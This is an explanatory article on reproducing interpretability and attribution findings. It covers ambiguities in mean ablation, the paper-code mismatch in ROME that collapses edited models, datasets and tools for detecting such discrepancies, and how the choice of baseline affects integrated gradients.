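# Reproducing interpretability findings: code, prose and mathematics as records of method

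## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability finding?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in the field's mechanistic branch as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Attribution research, a neighbouring field, scores how much each part of an input, each component or each training example contributed to an output. Both fields produce measurements on trained networks, and other people can rely on a measurement only if they can make it again. That depends largely on what the original researchers wrote down and in what form.

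### Inside a transformer

Most current work studies transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input using those weights.

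The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and is just the sum of the original encoding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

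The arithmetic of a single head matters for what follows. In the account of Elhage and colleagues it takes three steps:

1. From the residual stream $x_j$ at each position $j$, the head computes a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. At each position $i$ it mixes the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern, meaning how much position $i$ draws on position $j$.
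3. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, $h_i = W_O r_i$, and adds $h_i$ to the residual stream.

So "the head's activation" could mean the values, the pattern, the mixture or the output.

### What a finding looks like

A much-studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences containing two names. One sentence opens with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to"; the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The paper reports that 26 attention heads produce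 most of this behavior. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a subset of components a circuit.

Researchers can't tell which heads carry out a task by inspecting the weights, so they use interventions, changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. Ablation is an intervention that replaces the activation with an uninformative value. A circuit is faithful if most of the behaviour remains when a researcher ablates everything outside it.

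Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gives a simple example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

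### "We mean-ablated the head"

Take a sentence that could appear in almost any paper in this field: "we mean-ablated the head". It means that the researchers replaced the head's activation with its average. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula

$$f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation of some component on input $x$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset. As a general definition this is fine. To run it, though, someone has to pick the dataset, decide whether the average also runs across token positions, and decide which tensor (array of numbers) $f$ stands for.

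An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model should continue "The old keys here" with "are" rather than "is", and we measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". On this sentence the difference is 3.0. One head contributes 2.0 at the last token, and the rest of the model contributes 1.0. The head gives half its attention to the noun, whose value vector would contribute 4.0 at full attention. On other plural sentences the head gives the noun only 0.4 of its attention, so it contributes 1.6. On singular sentences the noun's value is −4.0 and the head contributes −1.6. The head adds nothing at the three earlier positions. Assume that every sentence has four tokens with the noun in the same place, and that no later layer reacts when the head's output is changed.

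| What the researcher averages | The head now supplies | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head output, plural sentences, last token only | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Head output, plural sentences, all four tokens together | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Head output, half plural and half singular sentences, last token only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Value vectors, plural sentences, each token separately | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

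All four rows are fair readings of "we mean-ablated the head". The head accounts for 13% of the behaviour under the first reading, two-thirds under the third, and none under the last. The last reading gives none because the noun's value is 4.0 in every plural sentence, so averaging the values changes nothing, and the head still applies its attention of one half.

Wang and colleagues had to deal with the gap between the first and third rows. Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference sentences and keeps whatever is constant. Every one of their task sentences repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have left that fact intact after the ablation. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a noun in another. They decided against using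 zeros because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset.

Some choices turn out not to matter. Replacing the mixture $r_i$ with its mean gives exactly the same result as replacing the output $h_i$ with its mean, because the step between them is linear. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from two ways of zeroing a head. One lets all later heads recompute their attention patterns, and the other holds those patterns at the values recorded in an untouched run. A reader can't tell which choices are harmless until somebody tries them.

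### Why so much rests on the code

In much of machine learning, training is the hard part to reproduce. An interpretability researcher usually starts with a trained model, which is identical for everyone who downloads it if its weights are public. The researcher then builds a measuring instrument, which consists of an intervention, reference data and a metric.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make the dependence explicit. They define the importance of a component $e$ as

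$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}}))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M_e(x))].$$

Here $Y$ is the metric, $x$ the ordinary input, $x_{\text{corr}}$ an altered version of it, and $M_e(\cdot)$ the activation of the component on a given input. Changing how the altered inputs are made changes the score, even though the model stays the same. They conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component", and that a circuit is a product of both the model and the measuring pipeline. The direction of the substitution is also a choice. Their score measures the effect of putting an altered activation into an ordinary run, while several popular circuit-finding methods commonly put an ordinary activation into an altered run and measure how much of the original behavior it restores.

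In a program, each of these parts takes a few lines. Suppose the head's outputs are in an array ordered by sentence, then token position, then vector entry. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, `outputs.mean(dim=0)` averages over sentences and gives a separate mean for each position, as in the first row of the table. `outputs.mean(dim=(0, 1))` averages over positions too, as in the second row. Few authors would think to mention this difference in their paper, but it changes the drop from 0.4 to 1.6.

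Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six choices that together define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to act on a component, a connection or a whole path
- what value to put in
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

One study compared seven published works and found that no two made the same six methodological choices. It also found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to those choices. The choice of metric is in addition to these six.

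### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

A rerun executes the original code again. If it produces the same numbers, the release is complete and the published numbers come from it. But a rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code. Code that averages over all four tokens will return a drop of 1.6 every time, whether or not its author meant to average that way. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, lists the replication of mistakes as a concern and, for that reason, finds real value in rebuilding a method from its description.

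Reruns often fail for mundane reasons. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated evaluator to check interpretability studies produced by AI agents, and many of the failures were caused by missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Such failures are flaws in the release but little evidence against the claim. The paper also describes an error that no rerun would have caught. One study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. A rerun may well produce the same number, but that number doesn't support the conclusion.

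To reimplement a method, a researcher writes new code from its description without copying the original. If the results agree, this is much better evidence than rerunning the original code, since two people would have had to make the same mistake independently. Agreement also shows that the description was good enough to work from. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the description may have left out a choice, or either program may have a bug.

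A replication tests the same claim with new data, a new model or a new procedure. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested whether one head's effect in the IOI circuit stays steady when an earlier head changes. In the median run, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size. They then fixed their criteria in advance and tried 24 new prompts, which met the criteria in all eight sentence templates. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first prompts, although running new prompts through the old code would repeat any mistake in it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) varied the procedure. They first set components to zero, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and came to the same conclusions. When a replication fails, the claim may be false, or it may be true in fewer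 cases than its wording implies. For example, if the invented head matters for "keys" but not for "children", the first measurement was still correct.

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) finds a "bewildering range" of terms for reproducibility, with conflicting meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the authors' own materials and "replicated" when the team builds everything independently. Until that year ACM used the two words the other way round, and older badges keep the older meaning. Pineau and colleagues reserve "replicable" for new data and call a result "robust" if it survives a different analysis of the same data. They class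 reimplementation as a test of robustness. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses "replicability" for a step-by-step copy of the original pipeline, which is close to the opposite of ACM's current usage. When a paper says that a result "replicates", it's worth checking what its authors did.

### Three records of a method

Someone reimplementing the ablation can work from up to three records: the code, the paper's prose, and any mathematics it contains. The code is often in notebooks, which are documents that mix runnable code with its output and comments.

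Code settles every question in the table, at least for the run it produced, but it often doesn't explain the choices behind it. Someone who sees `dim=(0, 1)` can't tell whether the author wanted that average, typed it out of habit or copied it from an example. Code can also depend on things outside itself, such as an unreleased data file or a particular version of a library. In a notebook, an author who ran the cells out of order may have saved a result that the same cells won't give when run from top to bottom.

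Prose is good for explaining purpose. "We mean-ablated the head to remove information about singular and plural" is no more technical than the original sentence, but it identifies the third row, because only averaging over a mixed set of sentences removes that information. Prose tends to omit choices the writer didn't notice making. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate results from 255 papers, which succeeded for 85% of papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors did not reply. They add that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates how much the missing details mattered.

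Mathematics can close an ambiguity with a single symbol. Written as

$$\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} h_t(x),$$

the mean belongs to one position $t$ and to the head's output $h$, which rules out the second and fourth rows. But $\mathcal{D}$ is only a letter until someone publishes the sentences. Nor can an equation guarantee that the program carried it out.

The records can therefore contradict each other. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), a collection of such cases, defines a paper-code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method in the publication and its implementation. It traces these conflicts to ordinary causes: one person writes the paper and another the code, someone simplifies the text for readability, or a late change to the code never reaches the manuscript.

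### Why two results differ

Suppose two teams ablate the invented head, and one reports a drop of 0.4 and the other 1.8. The first explanation to rule out is chance. A different sample of plural sentences might average 1.7 instead of 1.6, which would make the drop 0.3. This variation shrinks as the sample grows, and it is unlikely to produce a drop of 1.8.

More data doesn't shrink a difference that comes from defensible choices of method. Two teams working from different rows of the table will disagree until they adopt the same row. Méloux and colleagues resample the data to measure sampling variation, and separately vary the method on fixed data to measure the effect of such choices.

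Results can also differ because of an error. Suppose the second team padded its sentences with four blank tokens to make them all the same length, and its code included the blanks when averaging over positions. The mean falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the drop becomes 1.8. The team would fix this as soon as someone pointed it out, but no one could detect the mistake from the number alone, because 1.8 lies between the legitimate results of 1.6 and 2.0.

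Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, encountered all three when running thousands of combinations of published settings on the IOI task. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements about the circuit 73.2% of the time. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced this to 73.1%, and fixing the metric reduced it to 59.4%. One of the seven documented search objectives crashed in all 220 of its runs because of a fault in the library's code.

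Real cases are rarely this easy to classify. In one study that *The Story is Not the Science* examined, repeating the work produced an overlapping circuit with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.66 in the original. The gap appeared in all three evaluation runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That leaves an unstated choice or a mistake. To tell which, someone has to compare what the original code did with what its authors meant it to do.

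## What happens when a paper's equation and its code disagree?

In 2024 two groups compared the paper's equation with the released code for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing one fact in a language model. The code used a slightly different formula. For most facts the difference hardly matters, but for a few it wrecks the model.

### From locating a fact to editing it

ROME began as a test of an interpretability claim. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") so that the model lost the answer, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought it back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right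 answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of the effect ran through the MLP blocks, so they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of its name.

If so, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of those blocks. An MLP block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them, and Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The vector going in is a key, which represents the subject. The vector coming out is a value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs three quantities:

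- The key vector $k_*$ is the input to $W$ at the subject's last token. It varies with the words that come before, so the paper defines it as an average over random prefixes, in practice 50 snippets of 2 to 10 tokens.
- The value vector $v_*$ is an output that makes the model answer "Paris". An optimiser searches for it, with a penalty for altering the model's general idea of what the subject is.
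- The matrix $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of other text, is the uncentred covariance of the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. It records which directions the existing keys use most.

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to send $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ while disturbing the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. This problem has an exact solution:

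$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the output we want and the current output. The second is a direction chosen to interfere little with other keys. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change. When $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k_*$, the denominator cancels, leaving exactly $v_*$.

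### What the released code computed

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, wrote out the formula that the code follows. Call the prefix-averaged key $\bar{k}$ and the key from the bare prompt, with no prefix, $k^u$. The code adds

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^u)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top k^u}.$$

The code uses $k^u$ in two of the four places where the paper's formula has $\bar{k}$. The mistake is easy to overlook because one function computes the row vector, averaging over the prefixes, while another computes the rest from the bare prompt, and each looks sensible on its own. The program even prints the denominator, up to a scale factor, at every edit under the label "Division Factor".

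Multiplying the code's new matrix by $k^u$ still gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit works on the bare prompt however badly the two keys match. The standard success test uses that prompt. The mismatch does affect the size of the update.

As an invented example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that the denominator is the dot product of the two keys. Keys have two entries and values have one. The layer currently outputs 0 for every key, we want it to output 1 for our subject, and the averaged key is $\bar{k} = (1, 0)$.

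| Formula | Bare key $k^u$ | Denominator | Update to $W$ | Output for averaged key | Output for bare key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Paper | (0.01, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Code | (0.01, 1) | 0.01 | (100, 0) | 100 | 1 |

The two formulas nearly agree when the keys point in similar directions. When the keys are almost at right angles, the dot product is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update a hundred times too large. The bare key still gives the requested 1, but an unrelated key such as (0.5, 0.5) gives 50 instead of 0. In a real model, the later layers would receive very large vectors for text unrelated to the edit. The paper's formula avoids this, but in the third row the bare key gives 0.01, so the edit fails when someone types the bare prompt.

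### Two diagnoses

Meng and colleagues intended ROME to edit one fact at a time, but others began applying it repeatedly to the same model. After an unpredictable number of edits, the model would start repeating a single word and fail at unrelated tasks, and further edits would no longer work. Gupta and colleagues call the edits responsible "disabling edits". They first looked for an explanation in ROME's optimisation objective, found none, and then examined the code.

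They built two consistent versions: r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as the paper specifies, and p-ROME uses the bare key everywhere. They tested both on 5,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues created for ROME. The score below is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edit succeeds, how often it still works when the prompt is paraphrased, and how often facts about neighbouring subjects stay unchanged.

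| Version | GPT-2 XL, separate edits | GPT-J, separate edits | GPT-J, 5,000 edits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 89.35 | 89.32 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 89.18 | 92.22 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 87.15 | 91.42 | 75.64 |

The last column shows the largest effect. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, 62.43% of edits made with the original code passed the success test, compared with 97.92% of those made with r-ROME. The correction matters much less for separate edits. Gupta and colleagues also report better generalisation to paraphrases, but only GPT-J improved. On GPT-2 XL, the paraphrase score fell slightly, from 96.38 to 95.75.

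Meng and colleagues reported a score of 89.2 for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Gupta and colleagues ran the original code on 5,000 records and got 89.35, so the published score reproduced almost exactly even though the code did not match the equation.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch. They compared edits known to cause collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones, examining the numerator and denominator of the update separately. The numerators were broadly similar in size in both groups, but the denominators were over a hundred times smaller in the collapse cases. They then used the averaged key everywhere in the update and called the result C-ROME (Consistent-ROME), which is the same correction as r-ROME.

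They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The perplexities below are the highest they saw after any single edit in the collapse group.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
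| Perplexity after the original code | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Perplexity after C-ROME | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |

Since C-ROME changes only the keys, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, but it doesn't explain why most edits were safe. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Yang and colleagues noticed that nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. In these models, a token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's key is unlike those of later tokens. In the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lay on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The bare key of a one-token subject at the start of a prompt falls within this tight cluster, but the averaged key lies far from it because the added prefixes mean the subject is no longer first.

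Two further checks support this explanation. Adding random text in front of the harmful prompts made their bare keys look normal. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B automatically place a special token before every input. The edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J didn't break these models until Yang and colleagues removed that token. It is less clear why the first token behaves differently. Giving it the second token's position encoding reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but didn't help in GPT-J.

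The pattern also suggests why the problem could go unnoticed in the original evaluation. Yang and colleagues worked with 77 collapse cases for GPT-2 XL. If those are nearly all the collapse cases among CounterFact's 21,919 records, a test on 7,500 records would contain about 26. Each would still pass the success test, and averaging over the other 7,474 records would hide anything else that went wrong. When one model is edited many times in sequence, a single such case is enough to ruin everything after it.

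### Which conclusions were about the code

People who ran ROME's released code found that one edit can destroy a model. They also concluded that ROME is useless for repeated editing because the model suddenly collapses. Both findings were correct for the code, but they didn't describe the method in the ROME paper.

r-ROME does not prevent gradual decline. With it, GPT-J kept 80.62% of neighbouring facts after separate edits and 59.52% after 5,000 in a row. The updates also kept growing, and performance on other tasks still fell after many edits. Gupta and colleagues call this "an inherent limitation of ROME" and don't try to solve it. Yang and colleagues leave cumulative damage out of their study.

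The correction also revealed a failure that the faulty code had hidden. On the collapse cases, C-ROME's edits succeeded only 5.19% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama 2 7B, whereas ordinary edits usually succeed over 90% of the time. As in the third row of the invented example, the matrix stores the new fact under the averaged key, but the bare prompt supplies a very different one. Yang and colleagues raised the success rates to 100%, 100% and 91.27% by adding a random prefix to the prompt at test time. This shows where the new fact was stored, but it doesn't change the model, so the plain prompt will still usually produce the old answer. Even with the prefix, the edits survived paraphrasing in only 17% to 33% of these cases. Llama 2's own collapse cases, whose subjects end in a full stop, remain unexplained.

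The correction barely affects the original interpretability claim. The evidence from editing was that changing one MLP block can change one fact and leave neighbouring facts mostly alone, and r-ROME does this about as well as ROME on GPT-2 XL. If the two versions had scored very differently on separate edits, the argument would have depended on a formula that does not appear in the paper.

### What later work did with the correction

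The correction has spread unevenly. In August 2026, the README of the official repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, did not mention the mismatch. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), covers r-ROME and attributes the collapse to the implementation, but it calls the result a "complete resolution of collapse" and omits the gradual decline that Gupta and colleagues list among their limitations.

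Other papers still treat collapse as a property of ROME. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which studies how to reverse edits, reports that ROME raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51 and that in extreme cases ROME edits can push perplexity into the tens of millions. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) attributes the decline under repeated ROME edits to noise that the edits add to the weights. Mismatched keys would produce some of that noise if the experiments used the original code, but none if they used r-ROME, in which case the explanation would be about the method.

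Many researchers run ROME through EasyEdit, a Python library that collects editing methods, instead of the official code. In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had fixed "computational bugs" in ROME and in MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, and had updated a published table of results. The announcement didn't identify the bugs. In July 2026, *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper on a tool built on EasyEdit, reproduced the collapse by editing a model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". Perplexity rose 50-fold, and the denominator was three orders of magnitude outside its usual range. Either the 2024 fix dealt with something else or the tool ran an older copy. The paper concludes that the earlier findings about collapse generalise to new cases, which is true of the code it ran.

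Users can't always tell when a library is at fault. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, dropped a method called MEND after unexpectedly poor results, which it attributed to a likely implementation error in the editing library. It kept ROME, which it ran with EasyEdit's default choice of layer. MEND's poor average had raised suspicion, but ROME's mismatch is harder to notice this way because it barely changes the average.

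### How common are such conflicts?

The discrepancy in ROME came to light because its consequences were dramatic. Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked for paper-code discrepancies more widely when they built SciCoQA. They count only mismatches that change the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They exclude bugs unrelated to the paper's description, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and routine engineering such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

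They sort the remaining discrepancies into three types. In a *difference*, the code does something different from what the paper describes, as with ROME's keys. In a *paper omission*, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out. For example, a team might average a head's output over all token positions but write only "we mean-ablated the head". In a *code omission*, the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

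Baumgärtner and Gurevych drew the real examples from GitHub issues, which users file to report problems with a code repository, and from published attempts to reproduce papers. They collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, had a small language model pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after reading them. GPT-5 extracted another 132 candidates from 171 reproduction reports, each covering a single paper, and 65 of these passed a manual check. A final check against each paper and its code left 92 discrepancies, 42 from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction reports, in 72 papers.

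Differences make up 55% of the 92 cases, but that share depends heavily on who found the cases. Of the GitHub cases, 71.4% are differences, while half of the cases from reproduction reports are paper omissions. This makes sense because a user reading the code beside the paper notices contradictions, while someone trying to get the same numbers finds out what the paper left out. A collection with more reproduction reports would have had a different majority.

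We can't use the 92 cases to estimate what fraction of papers have a discrepancy, since the collection includes only discrepancies that somebody noticed and wrote down. Some of the repositories are unofficial reimplementations. Nearly all the real cases come from computer science, mostly AI, and the collection gives no separate figure for interpretability.

The recorded cases seem to be a small part of the total. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 of the papers, on language and vision, and checked by hand the extra discrepancies that three language models had reported. Together with those already on record, this gave 129 discrepancies, an average of more than six per paper. But these 20 papers were already in the dataset, so they may have more discrepancies than average.

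### Finding them automatically

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also tested 22 language models, giving each one a paper and its code and asking it to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 real cases. Missed discrepancies were a bigger problem than false alarms. In the 20 papers checked by hand, 94.6% of the discrepancies that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model, reported were genuine, but it found only 41.1% of the 129 genuine ones.

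Code omissions were the easiest to find and paper omissions the hardest. To find a code omission, a model can check the code for each claim in the paper. Finding a paper omission is harder because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and the model has to decide which of them matter. Long inputs also lowered the detection rate, and most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

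*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) searches for discrepancies between a paper and its code in both directions. One set of AI agents extracts claims from the paper and checks them against the code. Another set picks out notable pieces of code and looks for them in the paper. This split alone raised the share of known discrepancies found from 58.70% for a single agent to 75.00%, but precision, the share of reports that were genuine, fell from 91.53% to 74.19%. Some agents read too much into a vague sentence in the paper and reported that the code didn't match their reading. Others reported trivial code as missing from the paper.

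Dude addresses both problems. Agents on the two sides re-examine disputed claims for up to two rounds, going back to the paper's wording. A filter then drops code that is unimportant for the particular paper. For example, 8-bit arithmetic is essential in a paper on compressing models but incidental in one on a new attention design. With both steps and GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Dude found 80.43% of the known discrepancies with a precision of 93.67%. The gain over a single agent, averaged over four underlying models, was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points.

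The 80.43% is best compared with the single agent's 58.70%, because Liu and colleagues ran both. The 46.7% came from older models, and a different language model judged which answers matched.

Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 papers with public code from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026. It reported 48 discrepancies, 45 of them valid. That is an average of more than two valid discrepancies per paper, and the papers had not been chosen for known discrepancies. However, the sample is too small to give a rate for the field, and the system's developers selected it.

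## Which unstated choices change a feature or training-data attribution?

ROME's code departed from the equation in its paper. Two people can follow the same published attribution equation and still get different scores, because each has to supply some of its quantities. Some circuit searches also rely on such scores.

### One formula, several answers

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. Using it to score inputs fails where the output has levelled off. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

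Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there". The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

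Here $F$ is the model's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and we want to explain its output of 6 at (2, 3). From the baseline (0, 0), the line to this point runs through $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the line, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x_1$ gives a score of 3. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the change of 3 in $x_2$ also gives 3. Changing the baseline to (1, 0) makes the scores unequal. $x_1$ now changes by only 1 and scores 1.5, while $x_2$ scores 4.5, three times as much.

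| Baseline | Calculation | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Exact | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | Exact | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | Four steps, left-hand sum | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| (0, 0) | Four steps, right-hand sum | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| (0, 0) | Exact, without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | Exact, output converted to a probability | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

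Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. Both baselines pass, since the output is exactly zero at each. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, which takes judgement. They note that a black image and an image of pure noise both qualify for an object recognition network, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replace each word with a vector of zeros, which is not a valid input to the model. In a translation model, they kept the markers at the start and end of the sentence and set everything else to zero.

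Even "we used a zero baseline" can mean either a black image or a tensor of zeros. These differ for the many image models whose inputs have had the average colour subtracted. For those models, a tensor of zeros is a flat image of the average colour, and a black image has nonzero values. *Integrated Gradients* in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses zeros if the user gives no baseline.

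Implementations also differ in how they approximate the integral with a sum. A left-hand sum with four steps takes the gradient at $\alpha = 0$, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It misses the steepest part of the line and gives 2.25 for each input. The sum in the original paper uses the right-hand end of each step and overshoots. The Xplique library uses the trapezoidal rule, and Captum defaults to 50 points of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a more accurate scheme. Both would give exactly 3 for each input here because the gradient changes at a constant rate.

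This difference shrinks with enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, although their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and Captum can report the gap. In our example, 20 right-hand steps give a total of 6.3, which is 5% too high. The check would reveal the error in the left-hand sum, whose total is 4.5, but not a change of baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), because both totals are 6.

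### Which output, and how to draw it

$F$ can be a logit or the probability that the model computes from it, and "the model's output" could mean either. In the last row of the table, the logistic function turns $x_1 x_2$ into a probability, which lowers the share of $x_1$ from 25% to 17%. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ matters most near the end of the line, where the probability is almost 1 and hardly changes.

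Some software, including Captum, makes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ optional. Captum applies it by default. Without it, Captum returns the average gradient, and $x_1$ outranks $x_2$, although the full formula ties them. Captum's documentation calls the version without the factor "local" attribution and the version with it "global".

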